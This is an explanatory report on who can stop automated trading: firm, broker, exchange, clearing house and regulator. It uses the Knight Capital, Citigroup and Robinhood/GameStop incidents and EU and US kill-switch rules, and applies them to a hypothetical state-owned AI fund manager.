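# Who Holds the Stop Button over Automated Trading and an AI Fund Manager

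## How an automated trade travels, and where it can be stopped

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets by computer programs that choose the timing, price or size of orders without a person approving each one. Many firms now rely on such programs for most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that sets standards for wholesale markets. A faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, so the institutions that handle its orders keep ways to stop it. A stop is any act, by anyone, that prevents an automated trader from trading further. Examples include a trading firm switching off its own program and a government barring a fund from using its bank account.

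### The path of one order

Suppose a fund wants to sell 200,000 shares in one company. After a person or program at the fund makes that decision, an execution algorithm splits the sale into several hundred small orders and spreads them over the day to avoid pushing the price down too far. Before each order leaves the firm, software checks it against fixed limits: how far its price may be from the market price (a price collar), how large the order may be, and how large the total position or losses may become. A limit can be a hard block, which rejects the order and which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, which gives a warning that the trader can dismiss. FMSB describes these limits as gateways outside the AI layer, so they still apply if a model produces a nonsensical order. The fund can switch the program off to stop new orders, and it can withdraw orders still waiting at the exchange.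 Unlike anyone further along the order's path, the fund also knows what the program was supposed to do.

Most funds are not members of the exchange and reach it through a broker. A broker that clears its customers' trades has to pay if a customer cannot, so it has its own reason to set limits. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper based on interviews with more than 30 market participants and software vendors, lists several places where a broker can check a customer's orders. The broker can route them through its own server, inspect the limits on the customer's server, or set limits on the exchange's machine if the exchange allows it. Some brokers relied on the exchange's checks instead. A broker can also refuse a customer's new orders and ask the exchange to cancel the waiting ones, but only for orders sent through that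 broker.

At the exchange, the order may face another set of limits before it enters the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. It then trades at once or waits until someone accepts its price. The exchange can remove waiting orders directly. A kill switch cancels one trader's waiting orders and blocks new ones, and the firm, the broker and the exchange may each have one. The exchange can also cancel completed trades, but this is awkward because the trader on the other side loses the deal too, and may have done nothing wrong and already made other trades that rely on it. The Chicago Fed therefore urged exchanges to tell traders as fast as possible whether their trades would stand.

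Once two orders match, the clearing house stands between buyer and seller until the trade settles, and it requires deposits against default. It has no control over orders still waiting at the exchange, but it can raise the deposit or refuse further trades from a broker, who will then have to restrain its customers. At settlement, the shares go to the buyer and the cash goes to the fund's custodian, the bank that holds its assets. A freeze, which is an order that bars a particular fund or account holder from trading or moving its assets, can take effect at this stage. Unlike a kill switch, which acts on orders, a freeze can also tie up what the fund already owns.

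The regulator handles none of this traffic and monitors it through reports. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) draws on about a billion rows of market data a day, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), and plans an AI "first responder" to help supervise around 9,000 smaller firms that report their trades. To stop a trader, a regulator has to instruct someone on the path, usually the firm, its broker or the exchange.

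A trader that runs on a rented AI model also depends on the model's supplier. If the supplier withdraws the model, the trader stops making new decisions. Orders it has already sent stay at the exchange until they trade or expire, or until someone cancels them.

### What a stop leaves in place

After a kill switch cancels a fund's open orders, the fund still owns the shares it has already bought and can lose money on them. Suppose a faulty program buys a million unwanted shares at $50. The kill switch works instantly, but the price falls by 4% over the next hour, and the fund loses another $2 million without sending an order. If it bought the shares with borrowed money, its broker may demand further deposits as the price drops. A block on all new orders also blocks the sale that would end the loss, so a usable stop needs either an exception for orders that shrink a position or a person with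 authority to sell by hand.

The timing of a stop also matters when a program takes offsetting positions. It may buy shares and sell futures on the same shares, earning a small difference in price while the two risks roughly cancel. If the stop comes after the purchase but before the sale, the trader holds the shares without the futures and bears the full risk of a fall in the market.

A trading halt pauses all trading in one security or a whole market. Exchange staff order some halts. Others, called circuit breakers, start automatically when a price moves by a set amount. Unlike a kill switch, a circuit breaker works without anyone knowing which trader is at fault, which makes it useful when many programs react to one another and none of them is broken. But it also stops traders whose programs are sound, including a pension fund that urgently needs cash, and it does nothing about a trader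 whose losses don't move the market price. Traders still hold their positions during a halt, as they do after a kill switch is used, and the prices of related securities may keep moving on other exchanges. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of market-wide stops for faulty AI models.

### Two errors and four parts of delay

A wrongful stop halts a system that was working properly, either by mistake or for an improper purpose. A missed stop is a failure to halt a system that needed stopping, or to halt it in time. Tightening any fixed limit makes missed stops less likely but wrongful stops more likely. A fund that halts its program after losing 1% in a day will catch many faults early, but it will also interrupt a working program on ordinary bad days. A 10% limit will rarely interrupt a working program, but it can let a faulty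 one lose a tenth of the fund. The damage from a missed stop appears in the accounts the same evening, while the damage from a wrongful stop is much harder to measure because it comes from trades the fund never made.

A politically motivated freeze is a wrongful stop that serves an officeholder's interest instead of the fund's lawful mandate. Better thresholds do not help against it, because the stop mechanism is working as designed but being used for the wrong reason. Protection has to come from rules about who may order the stop, who can review it and when it lapses.

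The cost of a missed stop grows with delay. That delay consists of the time needed to detect the fault, decide to stop, send the instruction to whoever can carry it out, and wait for the stop to take effect.

Total delay = detection + decision + transmission + taking effect

Suppose a faulty program buys $100,000 of unwanted shares every second. The staff take five minutes to notice and another ten to agree on a stop. Reaching the broker takes a minute, and the broker's kill switch works in five seconds. By then, 965 seconds have passed and the fund has bought $96.5 million of unwanted shares. A faster kill switch would have prevented at most $500,000 of these purchases. An automatic trigger, a condition fixed in advance that causes a stop without a human decision, would have prevented $60 million of them by removing the ten-minute discussion. A discretionary stop, which a person or committee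 decides on during the event, takes that time but allows them to consider circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the condition.

Trading problems can be hard to detect. When the Chicago Fed conducted its interviews, some exchanges sent brokers and trading firms a record of completed trades within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. One exchange could spot a runaway algorithm that moved the price sharply but not one that built up a position slowly. Many firms traded on several exchanges and settled at several clearing houses, and some used more than one broker, so at times no single institution saw everything a firm owned and owed.

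Runaway algorithms were also more common than the researchers had expected. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money and every exchange in the study had experienced at least one. One firm had a second because its fix for the first introduced a new fault. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time. The sample was small, and the figures are from 2012. Rules on algorithmic trading now require firms to keep the kind of pre-trade limits that FMSB describes, but these limits give little protection to a broker that sees only a small part of its customer's business.

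### AI agents in trading by late 2026

Most programs on this path follow rules that people wrote, or use a statistical model for one narrow task. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and is now usually built on a large language model. By late 2026, regulated firms used agents widely but seldom let them trade.

The best evidence on how financial firms use AI agents is a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which notes that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England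 And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026) reports that 30% used agents, mainly to retrieve information, draft documents, write software and run internal workflows, with some trading-related work.

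Older, simpler kinds of AI are used further into the trading process. Some firms in the European Union use AI in portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU markets regulator ESMA, calls the uptake uneven. According to FMSB, AI is typically one component of a larger system, where it might forecast trading volume or choose between exchanges. In February 2026, FMSB's members did not believe that generative AI, which includes language models, was trading directly in wholesale markets, and people supervised the systems that did trade.

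Traders expected this to last because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026). Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, gave some reason to discount such statements. Bond-market professionals described live use in core trading as limited, but Barnes suspected that firms talk in public about the more conservative end of what they are building. Breeden said autonomous AI was used mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly".

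Amateurs have been less patient. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer who taught Anthropic's Claude model his trading habits and gave it $100,000 of pretend money. In the first week it made one good call and a string of losing trades. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building a system that bets on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. The commentary also cites an analytics firm's estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a prediction market, but this second-hand figure deserves caution. The hydrologist's risk controls were in code the AI had written. In such a setup, the first independent check on an order may be the broker's, or the exchange's if there is no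 broker.

Academic results so far are weak evidence of whether agents can manage money. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies up to the end of September 2026. Eighty of them tested a system that issued trades on historical data, in simulation, on a benchmark or live, and only 47 of those explicitly reported transaction costs. If these costs are left out, a strategy that trades often can look profitable when it would actually lose money.

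Regulators have still grown more worried. In March, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets and judged the risks from advanced AI "likely to increase, potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to recent incidents as further evidence that agents are hard to control, individually or in groups.

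### A fund whose owner is also its regulator

A national AI fund manager would be an AI system that makes the investment decisions of a state-owned fund held for the public. None exists, although Norway's oil fund already uses AI in its work, so any account of how to stop one has to draw on other cases. With a private firm, the roles are fairly clear: the owners bear the losses and want faults caught, a regulator with no stake in the firm can step in, and the firm can challenge the regulator in court. With a national fund, the government owns the trader, appoints the regulator that supervises the brokers and exchanges, and can propose changes to the law that binds them all. A minister who wants to hold up share prices until an election, or to spare a friendly company from the fund's selling, could present a freeze as a safety measure. The same government might leave a faulty manager running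 because stopping it would mean admitting that the project had failed. Part of the fund's money would probably be abroad, with brokers, exchanges and custodians that answer to other governments with their own interests.

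## The trading firm's stop: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

A trading firm can stop its own program without asking anyone, and it knows better than any outsider what the program should be doing. Knight Capital and Citigroup both used this power late. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty order router and lost more than $460 million. At Citigroup in London, a trader cancelled a mistaken sale after about 14 minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

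### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that traded for customers and with its own money, and it accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

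The fault was in a router that took large "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped further child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

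In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag therefore started the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth, with no counter to stop it.

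The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. Some orders for early trading had run into the fault, and an internal system emailed staff an error message that named the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

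Before the opening, Knight had also received 212 customer orders that went to the faulty code. Once the market opened, the code kept sending child orders for each one, however many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and owing $3.15 billion of 74 others that it had sold without owning. Its eventual loss was about $10 million per minute of trading. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

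Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay came after the first sign of trouble. The trades collected in an account that held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The firm's position screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong that morning.

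Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that its technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The router handled 1% or more of US share trading, so an engineer who disconnected it on a hunch would have had to answer for the interruption if the fault proved minor. The SEC did not say whether this worry made anyone at Knight hesitate, but a written rule would have removed it.

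In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and once the new code was gone, the flag started it there as well, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. Undoing a release is a sensible thing to try when a system fails on release day, and it would have helped if the new code had been at fault. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis.

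Knight already had software that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such safeguard. Ten months earlier, another Knight desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data left over from a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system but did not check which others could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges.

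### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, the trading software worked properly but followed a wrong instruction. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the error minute by minute. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The two regulators fined Citigroup's London firm a total of £61.6 million.

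The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a customer's trade. At 08:54, on a British public holiday, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries. The trader checked the value in only one field on the screen. That field multiplied the number of units by a price from a data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

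At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks, and the other 646 came from soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings without first reading the list. One soft block applied to the whole basket, at $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because of the missing data. The trader overrode the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" on a second box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

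The trader could not override the hard blocks. They rejected any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed more than half of the basket's value. The remaining orders averaged about $670 million each and passed because they were under the limits.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Rejected by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
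| Rejected by the execution system on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The values are rounded and do not add up exactly. Some of the suspended orders had already partly traded. In all, the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the 646 soft warnings did not prevent any of those sales.

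Traders at the bank had learned to expect these pop-ups. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same type of desk explained that they appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. A warning that appears on most days and can be dismissed with one click gives little protection against a serious error. In 2020, the bank's internal auditors had also found that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks on this order system were appropriate.

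The missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. That was almost 70 times the sale the London trader intended, so it would rarely have interrupted normal work, but the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. London adopted the same limit 11 days after the error.

The orders began trading at 08:56:40. The execution algorithm spread them over the day as designed, so the early sales were small compared with the basket, but a broad index of European shares still fell just over 4% within five minutes. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring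 team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the customer's trade correctly. At 09:07 the risk screen showed the desk $800 million short, and the figure was growing quickly. The desk should have been $1.075 billion long, meaning it would gain if shares rose. The trader returned to the order system, found the basket and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30. Noticing the error had taken about ten minutes and depended on luck. Tracing it and cancelling the basket took another three and a half minutes.

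### The European duty to have a kill function

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, on any or all of the exchanges it uses, including orders that came from clients. It must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader, desk or client behind each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. Another article requires the firm's compliance staff either to have access to the kill function or to be able at all times to reach someone who does. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, so they applied to Citigroup's London firm in 2022.

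ESMA, the EU markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems may meet the duty with a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single button, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders, or any part of them, at once.

Article 12 alone would not have saved Knight. It covers orders that are still waiting, and Knight's router was making almost 1,500 trades a second. Cancelling the waiting orders would have achieved little unless someone also stopped the router from sending more. RTS 6 deals with this in a separate article on testing, which requires firms to ensure they can switch off an algorithm in stressed markets where necessary. Article 12 also doesn't specify when a firm must use its kill function, so a firm could have a perfect one and still leave its engineers, as Knight did, without a rule for when to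 use it.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) fills some of these gaps with non-binding guidance for national regulators. Its advice on pre-trade limits grew out of a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. Citigroup's orders traded in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, among other markets.

The briefing makes hard blocks compulsory. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, even if it delays the order. Traders may not get round a hard block by splitting the order, and any change to the limit should involve risk management and compliance. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, set at lower levels. Dismissing one should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, and repeated warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading. Retyping would have made it harder to dismiss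 646 warnings with one click, although a trader who has misread a form may type the same mistake twice.

The briefing also advises firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders and to check the running total of child orders against the parent. Knight's counter made this check until 2005. But the briefing does not discuss baskets of stocks, so a firm could follow this advice fully and still lack the limit that was missing in London.

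RTS 6 requires monitoring by both the trader and a risk control function independent of the trader. ESMA explains that the head of the trading desk is not independent enough and that an IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader. By this standard, Knight was wrong to leave the incident to its IT department. ESMA also expects written procedures for handling blocks that are triggered repeatedly.

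A firm that rents or buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. The briefing recommends contracts that let the firm suspend or end the trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help. But it also accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a supplier's system and may rely on the supplier's contractual promise to meet the technical rules. Such a promise does little to help during a fault that lasts minutes. To be sure it can stop the trading, the firm needs a switch under its own control between the supplier's system and the market.

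Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it deals specifically with AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk. ESMA therefore applies their ordinary duties to AI trading. It advises firms to consider new tests after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. It expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also asks them to account for AI trading signals when setting their limits, because an ordinary algorithm may turn those signals into orders with no person involved.

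Hard blocks work without these explanations. A $4 billion limit rejects a $444 billion basket whether a person or a model produced it. Explanations matter more when staff must decide whether to stop trading. If they cannot tell what a model's trades are meant to achieve, they will struggle to distinguish a fault from an unusual but sound trade, and they may wait as Knight's staff did.

### How far to rely on the firm

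The best argument for leaving the stop with the firm is that Citigroup's own controls, the slow execution algorithm and the trader's cancellation kept all but $1.4 billion of the mistaken $444 billion order off the market. No outsider could have judged the order as well, since only the bank knew that the trader meant to sell $58 million. The FCA notes that the algorithm's slicing hid the full size of the orders from the market. A firm can also easily correct its own control's mistake, because it can review a sound order that was blocked and send it again.

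Neither case shows a firm continuing to trade after it had understood the fault, and by then both had every reason to stop. The usual objection, that a firm will delay stopping because it would lose business and anger customers, applies more strongly earlier, when the firm sets its limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold to 15%, and it did not review the figure until after the error two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, according to the PRA, though only 31 of these changes are described as increases. Firms also set limits mainly with their own losses in mind. Investors who traded with Knight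 at distorted prices also had losses and gains, which did not appear in Knight's accounts.

There is stronger evidence that a firm may also fail to recognise its own fault. In May 2021, an exchange noticed before Citigroup did that the bank was sending it about 600 orders a second for one share. A software bug had disabled the bank's check for duplicate orders and its alerts. Citigroup's IT staff asked a trading desk for approval and cancelled the parent order within 18 minutes of the exchange's discovery, by which time the bank had generated more than a million child orders. Monitoring that depends on the faulty system can fail along with it, but an exchange can count incoming messages without relying on that system.

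Even the claim that a firm knows its system best needs qualifying, because the knowledge may be scattered. Knight and Citigroup knew what they had meant to trade but were much less sure what their systems were doing. One part of Knight's software had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. An outside reviewer found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them.

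Under Article 12, no outsider has a say when a firm stops its own trading, and there is no time limit or condition for restarting. The regulators published their findings 14 months after Knight's failure and two years after Citigroup's, and the findings concerned stops that came too late. Leaving the decision to the firm is reasonable when it is privately owned, because its owners pay for a needless stop and can replace the managers who ordered it. In a state-owned fund, whoever controls the managers also controls the stop, so a minister with enough influence over them could have them turn off the AI without issuing a formal freeze for a court to review.

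## The broker's and clearing house's stop: GameStop shares in January 2021

US law makes the broker that gives a fund access to an exchange responsible for blocking the fund's dangerous orders. The broker's clearing house can also suddenly demand money from the broker. On 28 January 2021, Robinhood, a broker with millions of small customers, had less than five hours to meet such a demand for about $3 billion, and it stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares.

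### The market access rule

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks. A broker that gave this "naked" access was legally responsible for every trade, but it might not know what a customer was trading and could not stop it. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

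Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule under which the SEC later fined Knight, ended naked access. Under *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker with access to an exchange must set a credit limit for each customer in advance and reject any order that would exceed it. The broker must also reject orders with implausible prices or sizes and orders that look like duplicates. It must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

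The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that exclusive control allows only the broker to adjust a customer's limit during the day. The broker may use software from an exchange or another supplier if the broker alone controls the settings and the supplier is independent of the customer. A supplier with no ownership link to the customer might not count as independent if the two have a material business relationship. The broker may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker.

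The broker sets the credit limit using its "reasonable business judgment", but should be able to show why it chose the figure. The rule gives customers no right to an explanation or an appeal when the broker rejects an order, and it does not mention a kill switch. A credit limit blocks new orders that would exceed it but does not cancel orders already waiting at the exchange.

### Kill switches that exchanges lend to brokers

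*How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2011) covered five exchanges and drew on the same round of Chicago Fed interviews as the 2012 paper. At all five, brokers and trading firms could phone the staff, who cancelled waiting orders by hand. Three also offered some kind of kill button, in some cases only to clearing firms and market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell).

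Exchanges now provide a kill switch as a standard tool. CME Group's *Kill Switch*, Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* and a 2020 Nasdaq guide each describe one. All three switches block new orders, but they differ in who can use them and what they leave in place.

| Exchange | Who can use the switch | What it cancels | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME (futures and options) | The clearing firm, the executing firm or CME | Orders for the day and longer-lasting orders | Market makers' bulk quotes, and all waiting orders if the market is closed or within 30 seconds of opening |
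| Cboe Futures Exchange | The trading member or its clearing firm | Waiting orders and quotes, if the user chooses this option | Waiting orders and quotes, if the user does not |
| Nasdaq (shares) | The member, and its clearing firm if the member requests this | Waiting orders on one Nasdaq market | Orders that Nasdaq has passed to other exchanges, and some late auction orders |

CME blocks new orders in under a second, but cancelling existing orders can take longer. Nasdaq's switch normally works automatically. The member sets a daily limit on the value it may trade, receives emails as it approaches that limit, and loses access once it exceeds the limit. To use the switch by hand, the member lowers the limit below the value it has already traded that day.

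Nasdaq runs three share markets and counts trading on each one separately, so a firm with a $500 million limit on each could trade almost $1.5 billion without triggering any of the limits. The switch also applies to a member's whole identifier, so a broker that uses it against one customer also stops any others trading under the same identifier.

To restart trading, Nasdaq members have to phone the exchange's trading desk, and at Cboe only the trading desk can reset the switch. This gives someone outside the firm a chance to ask whether the fault is gone. Cboe's block also lapses automatically when the system restarts for the next trading segment. This prevents a forgotten stop from continuing to block a trader, but a faulty program could start trading again if nobody has repaired it.

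### Four hours on 28 January

GameStop, a video game retailer, had become popular with small investors on social media, while professional investors had bet that its share price would fall. US share trades then took two days to settle, according to a Robinhood post reproduced in Markets Media's *Robinhood Blog* (2021). The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), the US clearing house for shares, takes a deposit from each broker to cover that period. According to an SEC notice, NSCC calculates the deposit overnight from the trades still unsettled at the previous day's close, and expects the money by about 10 a.m.

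Staff of the US House Financial Services Committee spent about 18 months investigating what happened next and published their findings in 2022. At 5:11 a.m. Eastern time, Robinhood received an automated notice that it needed $3.7 billion on deposit. It already had about $700 million there. The notice included a $1.3 billion charge for the risk of the unsettled trades and a $2.2 billion charge called the excess capital premium, which rises steeply when a broker has little capital relative to its risks.

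Robinhood's staff could not reach NSCC at first. At 6:07, a manager texted a former head of the clearing operation to ask what happened to a firm that could not pay, and he replied that it was time to wake the senior leaders. The leaders began meeting at about 6:30. In that and later conversations, they decided to let customers sell certain volatile shares but not buy them.

At about 8:15, officials at NSCC's parent company told Robinhood that they were prepared to cut the premium to less than $900 million. A new notice at 9:11, 19 minutes before the market opened, removed the premium. Robinhood was then $734 million short of its deposit, down from $3 billion four hours earlier, and it paid.

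If Robinhood had failed to pay, NSCC could have declared that it would "cease to act" for the firm, which another SEC document explains is NSCC's term for treating a member as in default. NSCC would then have taken over Robinhood's unsettled trades and sold them off, as it did with Lehman Brothers in 2008. That would have been more severe than a kill switch. NSCC had no dealings with Robinhood's customers, and Robinhood's executives chose the ban themselves, but NSCC's demand for money stopped those customers from buying as effectively as a switch would have.

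NSCC had already calculated that morning's bill from the previous day's trades, so the ban could limit only later bills. Robinhood therefore still had a reason to keep the ban after the waiver. The company's models showed that it needed $2.5 billion of new capital before customers could trade without restrictions. By Saturday 30 January, it was trying to raise $3.5 billion.

Customers kept their shares and could sell them, so the ban did not stop them from cutting a loss. But it removed buyers while leaving sellers in the market. The night before, Robinhood staff had warned that a ban on purchases could move prices or even cause a crash in some shares, since Robinhood's customers accounted for more than 10% of the market. GameStop closed on 28 January at $193.60, down 44.3% in a day, according to a separate memorandum for the House Financial Services Committee. The GameStop shares held by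 Robinhood's customers fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the ban to $1.2 billion the next day. Robinhood's ban cannot account for the whole fall, because other brokers had also restricted trading and several firms' systems had failed.

Robinhood's chief executive told Congress that the event was "unmodellable". The committee's staff disagreed. NSCC had published the formula for the premium, but Robinhood had left it out of its models. In mid-January, the firm had run a stress test that doubled its end-of-December deposit requirement of about $73 million. Examiners had suggested using the year's peak instead, which was about $300 million. Doubling that to $600 million would still have produced a figure far below the eventual demand, but it might have prompted Robinhood to raise money earlier. NSCC had also given brokers little reason to prepare for the premium, because it had regularly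 waived the charge over the previous two years and was more likely to do so when the total was large.

### Why a sound reason looked like a favour

Robinhood was short of money, which is a sound reason for a broker to limit purchases. But its staff had already decided not to give customers this kind of explanation. On 27 January, they were preparing a milder measure, a cap on how many of the volatile shares each customer could hold. A manager wrote that the real reason for the cap was the risk to the firm and the need to slow trading, and added, "But we shouldn't expose that."

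Customers who did not know the real reason for the ban could suspect a worse one, because the professional investors who had bet against GameStop stood to gain from it. The evening before the ban, Robinhood had also held tense talks with Citadel Securities, a market maker that paid Robinhood for its customers' orders. According to the committee's account, the two firms argued about those payments, which for GameStop were running at about 60 times the previous week's level, and agreed on a cap. Customers who knew only that the firms had spoken a few hours before the ban could not tell that the talks were about these payments.

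The waiver looked suspicious too. Robinhood's chief legal officer, a former SEC commissioner, had phoned a lawyer at NSCC's parent company to ask for relief. The two had once worked at the same law firm. Robinhood's executives said they never learned exactly why they got the waiver. NSCC later told the committee's staff that it had waived the premium for all six brokers that owed it, because collecting it could have endangered the wider market. The waivers totalled $9.7 billion. Treating the six alike is good evidence against a personal favour, and NSCC also refused to negotiate Robinhood's other main charge. But its rules gave little guidance on when to grant a waiver, so outsiders had little to check the decision against. *Games of hazard*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, called the waiver a bad precedent.

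If a broker announces that it cannot meet a deposit, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make the shortage worse. That could justify keeping the size of the shortfall private for a few hours, but it does not justify hiding that higher deposits on volatile shares were behind the ban. Robinhood published its account of clearing and deposits within days. A week later, Massa, Onaran and Leising reported in *Robinhood’s collateral-crunch explanation puzzles Wall Street* that risk professionals still could not understand why the firm had been so badly prepared.

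No outside body had to approve the ban or review it at the time. Brokers did not have to tell the SEC or FINRA, the industry body that supervises them, when they restricted trading. Investigations and lawsuits began almost immediately, but too late for customers who had wanted to buy that morning. The committee's staff recommended that brokers notify both bodies of any restriction, and that FINRA check that it is suitably narrow and lasts no longer than necessary. They also wanted NSCC to put its waiver policy in writing and the SEC to be able to review waivers.

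### When the broker needs the client

In a smaller case the same week, pressure from a client led a firm to reverse its own stop. Wolverine, a Chicago market maker, had two employees in its share business. They were struggling with the flood of orders from Robinhood, so Wolverine asked Robinhood to send its share orders elsewhere. A Robinhood executive replied that Wolverine would then lose Robinhood's options orders too, a much more valuable business. Wolverine's managing partner overruled the operations staff and kept accepting share orders.

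Wolverine's staff had no written rule to cite. One person had decided to stop, based on instinct and experience, which made the decision easier to overturn. The stop may also have been unnecessary, since the committee's account does not describe the system failure that the staff feared. Citadel Securities was in a stronger position because Robinhood was already proposing a cap when Citadel Securities told it to limit the payments or send its orders elsewhere.

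Brokers face a similar temptation when they set limits. Technology suppliers told Clark and Ranjan that some clearing firms might skip pre-trade limits for customers with direct access "in the race to get more business". This evidence is second-hand and dates from the year the market access rule took effect. The rule now forbids brokers from skipping the limits, but they can still set them high. The SEC staff's test of independence applies to the supplier of a broker's software but not to the broker, which always has a business relationship with the client it is supposed to stop.

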